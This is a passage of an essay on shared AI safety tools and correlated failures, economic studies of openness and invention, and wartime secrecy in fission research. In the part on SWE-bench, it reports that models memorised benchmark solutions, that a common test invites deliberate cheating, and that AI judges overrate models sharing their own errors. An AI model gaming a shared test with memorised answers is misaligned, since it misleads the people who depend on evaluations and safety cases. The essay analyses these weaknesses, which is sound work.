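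The table describes a common method. A common measurement is less dangerous, because the models themselves can still differ. Break the 5 per cent into a 25 per cent chance that a developer's model has the defect and a 20 per cent chance that its test misses it. Now let all four use one test, no better than the old ones, that either misses the defect everywhere or catches it everywhere. For all of them to fail, the test must miss the defect and all four models must have it:

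$$0.2 \times 0.25^4 = \frac{1}{1280}$$

That is 125 times more likely than with separate tests, but far below the 2 per cent chance with the shared tool. The chance that at least one developer fails drops from 18.5 to 13.7 per cent.

A common interface doesn't make the systems that use it more alike, but a security hole in the interface would expose all of them. A common process carries the least risk of a shared flaw, unless every company's process omits the same step.

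### Separate tools are not independent

The example's weakest assumption is independence. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other, and then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases.

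Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on fewer than 130 tests.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Some advocates of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally claimed only that independence failed for this program, and that it might or might not fail for others. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental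 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Much of the apparent safety of separate tools in the table comes from an unchecked assumption that they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something affects all four developers, such as an error in public data that they all train on, and that each developer's total chance of failure is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least one fails is still 16 per cent, but the chance that all four fail rises from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 100. The shared tool, at 2 per cent, only doubles that.

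Language models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. Some of that difference is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated people would choose them too. More worryingly, accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for models made by the same company. Leading developers may therefore have less diversity to lose than one would expect from separate companies.

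*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architecture as causes. But these correlations alone are little evidence that the models are alike, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If three people each wrote down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions resolved "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

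Similar mistakes also matter when developers use one AI model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. A shared safety test that uses an AI grader could therefore be worst at catching the faults that the grader also has.

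The company that maintains a shared tool can repair a defect once for everyone who uses it. But attackers have more reason to study a tool that protects several companies than one that protects a single company. And when developers use different tools, the first failure may warn the others before their own tools fail.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

A shared tool can do harm even when it works correctly. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies this with a model of two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates.

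In a hypothetical example, two firms choose from one excellent candidate and two poor ones. Each firm's own interviewers rank the excellent candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. An algorithm available to both firms does slightly better, with 52, 30 and 18 per cent. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

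If both firms use their interviewers, each has a 41.25 per cent chance of hiring the excellent candidate. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 42.75 per cent and its rival's falls to 40.6 per cent. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both firms with a 41 per cent chance, less than they started with.

When two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the second to hire gets the second choice on the same list. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second brings a fresh judgment to cases in which the first chose badly. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' separate rankings but leads to worse hires overall when both firms use it.

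The loss in the example is a quarter of a percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that in a broader version of the model, with any number of firms, self-interested choices achieve at least half the best possible total. The guarantee requires every source of advice to be more likely right than wrong about the order of any two candidates. If there is no limit on how badly sources can violate this condition, there is no limit on the loss. A shared safety tool with a systematic blind spot may violate it.

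Hiring differs from safety in that only one firm can hire the best candidate, whereas two companies can both repair the same fault. A second opinion is still useful in safety, as it is in hiring, if the companies tell each other what they find. Four developers who all run the best scanner find the same faults. If one of them instead runs a slightly worse scanner that works differently, the four may find more faults together.

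### When the shared yardstick is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a common test of programming ability. For each of its 500 problems, a model is given a real bug report from open-source software and must write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three reviewers per problem, and removed the bad ones. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched a model. OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

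By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Others checked for repairs to faults that the model had not been told about.

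That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the best score at the time. The slow progress may therefore have been due to flaws in the test rather than models reaching their limits.

The audit also found errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the solutions or problem descriptions from memory, in one case including a programmer's comment. The questioning model had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for that. Because the problems came from public code, developers could train on the answers without meaning to cheat. A common test would also be a convenient target for deliberate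 cheating, because one set of memorised answers would improve a company's standing wherever the test was used.

OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI. CAIS also moved its dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, partly to inform discussions about safety. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the set, estimated that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best model had scored 80.3 per cent. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lax that incomplete repairs could pass.

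These tests measure skill, but OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can distort safety cases, which are companies' arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A test that rejects correct work can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in which test the industry used, and it published the first audit when scores had stopped rising quickly. Its account has some outside support, since the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The case is a reason not to rely on a single test, but it does not support replacing public tests with private ones. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench because its problems were public, whereas a company's internal test may be just as bad for years without anyone outside knowing.

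### Getting stuck, and keeping others out

OpenAI could change its mind about SWE-bench twice in a year because no law or contract required it to use the test. Leaving an official standard is harder. Once Alder has three years of scores on one test, it can't switch to another without losing the ability to compare its new models with its old ones. Its customers and auditors know the old test, and regulators may have written it into their rules. If Alder is the only company to switch, it also loses the comparison with Birch, so every company may stay with a test that all of them think is poor. *Between Rigor and Reality* reports that the field has no established norms for when to retire or revise a test.

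The risk of lock-in is greatest where knowledge is changing fastest. According to the Singapore Consensus, some practices for managing AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, are well established, but those for groups of interacting agents are still being researched. Adopting a standard method for such groups now would probably lock in an early guess. Developers can agree on a process before they agree on methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its risk management vocabulary from an existing international standard, although it lists problems that remain unsolved. A company can promise to assess each model's risks before release while the best way to assess them is still in dispute, but it could also keep that promise with a worthless assessment. Another way to avoid an early mistake is to let experts publicly try to break several candidate standards before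 choosing one, as cryptographers did for encryption.

Whoever writes a standard can also use it against competitors. Suppose the rules require a $5 million outside examination of every model. One examination would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05 per cent of that revenue, and a newcomer with $20 million 25 per cent. The large company may support the rule sincerely and still gain from it. It can gain more by proposing a test its own models already pass, or an interface its own software already uses.

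Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the Singapore Consensus as individuals. They know things about AI systems that few outsiders do, and the document imposes no requirements. An industry standards body, such as the one planned in 2026, raises concerns about cartels partly because the same people could be writing binding rules.

Common methods can also help newcomers, as the abuse filters do, if the owners give them away. The cost to a newcomer depends heavily on what the standard requires. If it requires a result, such as no more than one real address revealed in ten thousand conversations, a small company can look for a cheaper way to achieve it, and several methods stay in use across the industry. Under a standard that requires Alder's filter, every company has to buy it and has the filter's faults. But a standard based on results depends on the test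 used to measure them, so people outside the companies must be able to inspect the test and replace it when it stops working.

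## Economic studies of openness and the pace of invention

Economists have studied the trade-off that Arrow described in two ways. Some have described industries in which rivals shared their designs. Others have used natural experiments, in which a change in law or circumstance opened or closed access to some knowledge but left access to similar knowledge unchanged, and estimated the effect by comparing the two.

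### Blast furnaces and pumping engines

In the 1850s, ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north-east of England, smelted ore in furnaces about 50 feet high. If a firm built a taller one that burned less fuel, it told its competitors about it at engineering meetings, in journals and during visits to the plant. The next firm built one a little taller. By the mid-1870s, new furnaces were about 80 feet high, and the temperature of the air blown into them had risen from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit. The firms had spent little on research. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) gave this behaviour its name. The information was available to everyone, including possible newcomers, unlike the know-how traded between steel minimills.

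The best-documented case is the steam engines of Cornwall, which *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes. Cornish copper and tin mines flooded easily, and the coal for pumping them was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. Mine owners therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The best engines of the early 1770s had a duty of 7 to 10 million. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, raised this to 18 million and later to about 26 million.

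Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of the money it saved on coal. They reportedly collected nearly £180,000 from Cornwall this way, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). Parliament had extended Watt's patent to 1800, and it was broad enough to cover most improvements other engineers might make. Jonathan Hornblower built an engine with a new two-cylinder design in 1781, but Boulton and Watt obstructed its development. They also refused to license their own invention to people who wanted to improve it.

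Progress seems to have stopped. Pole gives an average duty of 19.6 million for 17 Watt engines in 1793 and 15.8 million for 21 engines in 1798. Nobody had verified the earlier figure, and the later one came from a dispute about how well the engines worked, so the fall may not be real. But there is no sign of improvement. Watt inspected a Cornish engine with a duty of 27 million, called it perfect and said nobody should expect a better one.

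For eleven years after the patent ended, the mine owners saved on royalties and neglected their engines. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the engines to spread the best designs and make the engineers compete. It became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after Joel Lean, the mine manager who compiled it. The report listed each engine's duty, size, coal consumption, load and speed, with a description of the design. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, so an engineer could not simply claim a good result.

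| Year | Engines in the report | Average duty (millions) | Average duty of the best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

By 1838 the average engine in the report needed 60 per cent less coal for the same work than in 1813. Most of the gain came from small changes. Engineers raised the steam pressure, shut off the steam earlier in each stroke so that it pushed the piston by expanding, and took more care to prevent heat loss. They had no good theory of why this worked. The average Cornish engine had already passed a duty of 44 million when, in 1838, an engineer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed that figure and concluded that the Cornish reports must be wrong.

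Nuvolari credits the reports with markedly speeding up technical progress. The eleven idle years are evidence for his view, because they suggest that engineers needed to know what was worth copying as well as being free to copy it. But other things changed at about the same time. In 1812, Richard Trevithick built his high-pressure engine and let anyone copy it, and Arthur Woolf, another leading engineer, returned to Cornwall. The number of engines in the report also doubled, and owners of good engines had more reason to join.

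Some of the improvement may have come from embarrassment, since a published score can make people look after a machine properly even if they learn nothing from their rivals. An old Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park had a duty of 16 million when it first appeared in the report and averaged 32 million three years later.

Publication also did not keep the improvement going. Progress slowed after about 1846, although the reports continued until 1904. In 1873 the *Proceedings* of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers noted that duty had "greatly fallen off" over thirty years.

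### Why the mine owners shared

Investors in Cornish mines usually bought shares in several at once. A mine normally had 64 shares, which were easy to transfer. Someone who owned shares in two neighbouring mines gained when knowledge from one improved the other. Better engines also made Cornish ore deposits more valuable, just as better furnaces raised the value of iron mines in Cleveland.

The engineers had their own reasons to publish results. The mines hired them as independent consultants for one engine at a time, so a high duty in the report helped them win work. They rarely patented, partly because the mines had come to hate patents under Watt. When Woolf offered a patented engine in return for a share of the coal savings, most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818. In 1823 he invented an important valve and did not patent it.

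Sharing did not destroy the mines' profits. Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, argue that sharing destroys profits only when the new technology has driven out the old. Suppose copper sells for £80 a ton, a price set by less efficient mines elsewhere, and a better engine cuts one Cornish mine's costs from £60 to £55 a ton. Its profit rises from £20 to £25 a ton. If it shows the engine to a neighbour, the neighbour also earns £25, and the first mine loses nothing. The price stays at £80 because Cornwall has too few good sites to replace the other mines.

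Once the efficient producers can supply the whole market, they compete with each other and the price falls towards their own costs. A producer can then make money from an improvement only by keeping it secret, so sharing should end when the old technology disappears. Bessen and Nuvolari found that pattern in two American industries. Early makers of power looms shared many designs while their cloth competed with handwoven cloth and taxed imports, and the labour needed to weave a yard fell from about 40 minutes by hand to 8 minutes by 1835. After power looms took over the market for coarse cloth, around 1833, inventors patented the important improvements. American makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel used for railway track, exchanged plans and staff until 1877, when their rails first made up more than half of the market, and then tried to keep newcomers out.

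The steelmakers shared only with companies that had bought a licence, so their case supports private sharing more than open publication. The three cases were also chosen because sharing happened, so they can't show how often it fails. It failed at least once, in the textile districts, where people suggested engine reports like Cornwall's several times and nothing came of it. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes one partial exception, a Manchester association founded in 1855 that took the Cornish reports as its model. It identified members by number unless they agreed to be named, and it attracted only a small share of engine users. Coal was cheaper there, so the savings were smaller, but the industry was also organised differently.

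AI resembles the Cornish case technically, because engineers improve large models by trial and error, without a theory that predicts which changes will work, so records of other people's attempts are valuable. Commercially, it looks more like the textile districts. If Alder explains error replay to Birch, Birch can cut its prices and take Alder's customers, whereas Cornish mines didn't lose sales when a neighbour had a better pump. Some investors hold stakes in several AI developers, but the companies have mostly different owners. Their engineers are employees, whose best work may never appear under their names. AI developers also have no measure as hard to dispute as duty, as the trouble with SWE-bench showed.

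AI may still be at a stage when developers lose little by sharing. If every developer has more customers than its chips can serve, a cheaper method at Birch may take little business from Alder. But this gives developers no reason to go on sharing after the chip shortage ends.

### Restricted genes and expensive mice

Descriptions of Cornwall cannot show what would have happened there without the reports. Natural experiments give better evidence of the effects of openness, and several of the best concern biology.

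Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. Some genes appeared first in Celera's database. Academics could view them for free but could not freely share the data, and companies had to pay. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced all of them. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. She counted the papers linking each gene to a human trait or disease and the medical tests based on it.

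Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The effect outlasted the restrictions, which applied to any one gene for at most two years. Scientists who had begun working on an open gene apparently did not switch when a restricted one became open.

Williams compared genes that became public in the same year, and also followed individual genes as they moved into the public domain, because the public project may have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. Research on Celera's genes increased once the restrictions ended, which a permanent difference in interest cannot explain. Her estimate compares research on these genes with what would have happened if they had always been public. It doesn't count the benefit of having some of them earlier because Celera was also sequencing.

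In *Of Mice and Academics*, Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) studied laboratory mice engineered to develop cancer or to lose a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont, the chemical company that controlled the rights, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories and wanted a stake in any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that made the mice much cheaper and easier for academics to use.

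The comparison group was mice made by other methods, which the agreements did not cover. Murray and colleagues counted later papers that cited the original description of each mouse. If annual citations had risen from 10 to 15 for the affected mice and from 10 to 12 for the others, they would have credited the agreements with 3 of the 5 extra citations. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two groups share.

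Research using the affected mice increased, and much of the increase came from new researchers and new lines of work. This matters for the choice between open publication and private sharing, because a company that shares a method with only three chosen rivals will not reach the person who would have used it for something unexpected.

The agreements do not seem to have discouraged invention either, since scientists created new engineered mice as often as before. But academics care about more than royalties, and a company might have reacted differently. The timing also weakens the evidence, because NIH negotiated in response to scientists' complaints, which may have arisen because interest in these mice was already growing.

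### Keeping inventions secret, and publishing them sooner

Celera and DuPont restricted the use of things outsiders knew about, but during the Second World War the American government hid inventions altogether. It issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors who received an order could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the patent office suspended their applications. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

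Daniel Gross, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), compared fields and inventions that received many secrecy orders with others that received few or none. Inventors moved away from patenting in the affected fields. Other people built on the hidden inventions less and later, and fewer of the inventions reached the market. Secrecy also seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government wanted. Gross's study is the only one of these natural experiments that looks for a benefit of secrecy as well as harm.

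It is hard to separate the effects of the secrecy orders from those of the war. Officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military importance, and the same fields received enormous military budgets that shrank in 1945. An order also delayed the patent, so some inventors may have avoided the affected fields because they wanted protection sooner, not because they lacked information.

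A peacetime change in American law gives a cleaner test of timing. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent. Under a 1999 law, it began to publish most new applications 18 months after filing, about two years sooner than before. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so its timing did not change.

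After the law took effect, later patents cited American patents sooner and more often. Nearly identical patents became less common, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer companies were spending money on something a rival had already invented. Research spending also rose, by 4 per cent for companies in fields where patents had taken one standard deviation longer than average to appear.

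This answers only part of Arrow's worry that disclosure discourages research. The inventors still received patents, so their competitors could read the invention without being allowed to copy it. Alder would have no such protection if it published error replay without a patent. The citation results may understate the effect of disclosing a fully secret method, because the European version of each invention was already public and the law gave a careful reader little new information. They may also overstate how much people learned, since an application that is easier to find will attract more citations even if nobody learns more from it.

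### Permission to use what is already public

A published method is of limited help to a company that lacks permission to use it. In 1956 the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, which anyone could already read, to American companies without charge. The 7,820 patents made up about 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force and covered the work of Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor.

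In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared citations to Bell's patents with those to other patents of the same age and technical field. They found that inventors outside Bell built on its patents more after 1956. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 17 per cent and traced much of it to small and young companies. The increase occurred only outside the telephone equipment industry, where Bell remained the main manufacturer and the main customer, so a rival with free use of its patents still had almost nobody to sell to.

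The same could happen in AI. A newcomer that gets error replay for free still needs chips, data and customers. If the large developers control those, publication may help people in other industries more than it helps the developers' competitors.

### When gene patents made no difference

Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) also studied human genes in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, but they looked at patents instead of Celera's database and reached a different result. Comparing patented with unpatented genes would mislead, because companies patent the genes that look valuable, and scientists also study those more. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in how strict patent examiners are. If an application goes to a strict examiner more or less by chance, a rejection depends less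 on the gene itself.

Under either method, patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or products. A particular patent could still have caused harm if its owner enforced it aggressively.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Celera's terms limited who could obtain the data and pass it on. The patent study compared successful and failed applications, and scientists could read about the gene in either case. A successful application added the legal right to stop others from using the gene, but academic researchers often ignore patents. Owners who enforce their rights can still slow other people down, as DuPont and Bell seem to have done.

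The dispute over AI research is mostly about secrecy, so the Celera study is more relevant to it than the study of gene patents. But there is little reason to expect the same 20 to 30 per cent effect in AI. Unlike a gene sequence, which any biologist who has it can use, a training method may need months of adjustment and thousands of chips before it works.

### The limits of measuring pace

All of these studies rely on counts that may not measure progress. Nuvolari reports that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent in the period up to 1812 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852. Someone who looked only at patents would conclude that Cornish engineering had collapsed just as it became the best in the world. Citations are more informative, but an idea may be cited because it was essential or merely because somebody had to mention it.

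A comparison can also make a shift of effort look like an increase. Suppose two genes would each attract 10 papers, but a restriction on one leads a scientist to write a paper on the other instead. The restricted gene then has 9 papers, 18 per cent fewer than the open gene's 11, although the total has not changed. Some of the effect that Williams found could come from such shifts. They would still be a loss if scientists had moved to less useful genes, but a smaller loss than the percentage suggests.

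Missed discoveries are even harder to count, because no database lists the projects that companies never started. The studies of mice and of patent publication looked for signs that openness discourages invention and found none, but the scientists in the first were mostly academics and the inventors in the second kept their patents. Neither group was in the position of a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a training method that it must then publish.

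None of the natural experiments measures accidents or misuse. Every paper, patent and product counts as a gain, so a safer boiler and a more powerful explosive would each add one patent to the total. That is reasonable for medical tests and mine pumps, but for AI it leaves out the main objection to publishing capability methods, which is that a faster pace may itself be dangerous. Someone who fears a race could accept every estimate here and treat it as a reason for secrecy. The same estimates would favour publishing safety methods if safety research responds to openness as gene research did, but none of these studies tested that.

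## Historical cases of openness, secrecy and safety: fission, cryptography and nuclear power

Counts of patents and papers leave out accidents and misuse, which were the main concerns in some historical cases. In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to reveal publicly that uranium might power a bomb. In the 1970s, IBM's engineers kept secret a method of attacking many ciphers. After 1979, American nuclear plant operators began sharing information about their mistakes with each other, but not with the public. Each case happened only once, so nobody can compare it with what would have happened if the same people had chosen differently.

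### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle) hits an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which hit further nuclei. In 1935, before anyone had found a reaction that would work, he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists found scientific secrecy an alien idea and thought his reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

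In January 1939 Szilard, now in New York, heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If fission also released neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

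On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He raised the possibility of a bomb and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. At the end of the month Szilard and his friends cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and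 Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the important results secret but agreed to go along.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees only loosely attached to the Columbia group. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. Private copies would probably reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had found the crucial neutrons.

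On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Weart credits this paper with prompting physicists to alert the British and German governments, and perhaps the Soviet one. German officials may have needed less prompting. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that, as soon as the March results appeared, the head of research at the German Army Ordnance Office told his staff to collect every publication on fission. It dates the first government meeting of experts to 24 April, only two days after the second paper.

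The evidence supports the claim that publication helped start government programmes, including the British one that later contributed to the American bomb. It does not show how long silence would have lasted. Only Paris and Columbia were doing the neutron experiment that spring, so a pact between a few laboratories might have held for a while. But fission itself was public knowledge, and any well-equipped laboratory could have done the same experiment.

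### The graphite measurement

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Lew Kowarski, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* that until then his group and Fermi's had quoted and used each other's results in "a kind of collaboration by publication". American journals kept publishing on fission almost as before, so Szilard started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold back his calculations for a nuclear reactor.

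A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a cheaper moderator than heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to comply.

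In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. The German project settled on heavy water, and never had enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, but later research makes this doubtful.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) corrected the wartime measurements with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how readily a material absorbs neutrons. Pure carbon would measure 3.2.

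| Graphite | Measured at the time | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany, 1941) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX (United States, 1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer (United States, 1942) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT (United States, 1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe's figure was too high, but so were the American ones, because both sides relied on the same faulty measurement from the 1930s. The German graphite was also worse, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and which heating does not remove. The Americans avoided this problem in the winter of 1941–42, when they found a company in Pennsylvania that made its graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelworks needed the other kinds.

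The Germans also discovered, without the American figure, what had misled Bothe. He had burned some graphite and measured the ash to see how much of the absorption came from impurities, not knowing that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks and got the same puzzling result. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found boron in the German graphite. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

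Popp and de Klerk think the Germans gave up on graphite too easily. They cite 1947 letters in which Siemens claimed it could have supplied a purer product, and a 1980 analysis that found a larger reactor would have worked even with Bothe's figure. Park and colleagues suspect that the Siemens claim referred to heating, which would have left the boron in place, and they call the larger reactor impractical. Popp and de Klerk argue, more controversially, that the German scientists avoided progress so as not to interest politicians in a bomb, so they don't credit secrecy with the German failure either. On both accounts, publishing one more figure would probably have changed little.

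A slip by the *Physical Review* offers a rough check. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. On 15 June the journal printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step in that process but had not connected it to fission. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had already worked out that a reactor would produce a possible explosive, but he had picked the wrong element. The Berkeley paper, which reached Berlin that summer, showed the Germans the right one. It was a better hint than the carbon figure, yet Popp and de Klerk found that the Germans did no work on plutonium.

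### Censorship without a government

The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to restrict publication on fission, as Szilard had tried and failed to do. In June 1940 Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. An admiral had told Szilard in April that physicists could censor themselves if they liked, and the government took no part.

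Several things had changed since 1939. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, whereas Szilard had no job. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so a few editors could enforce the rule. The system worked even for the discovery of plutonium in December 1940. Inference (2021) notes that its discoverers sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and that the details were not published until after the war.

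But withholding papers could itself alert readers to secret work. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb in 1942, then wrote to Stalin when he got no answer.

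Flerov's letter may not have mattered much. According to the New York Review of Books, which dates the letter to April 1942, it is unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. A Soviet spy in London had already confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Soviet nuclear research had stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates Stalin's authorisation of new work to September 1942.

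Censorship therefore kept the carbon figure and the plutonium work out of the journals. It may have slowed the German project, but that is conjecture. It did not stop the Soviet Union from learning that its allies were building a bomb.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without protection, a thief could have recorded a message authorising a payment and resent it until the machine was empty. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 bits (ones and zeros), and anyone with the key can unscramble it.

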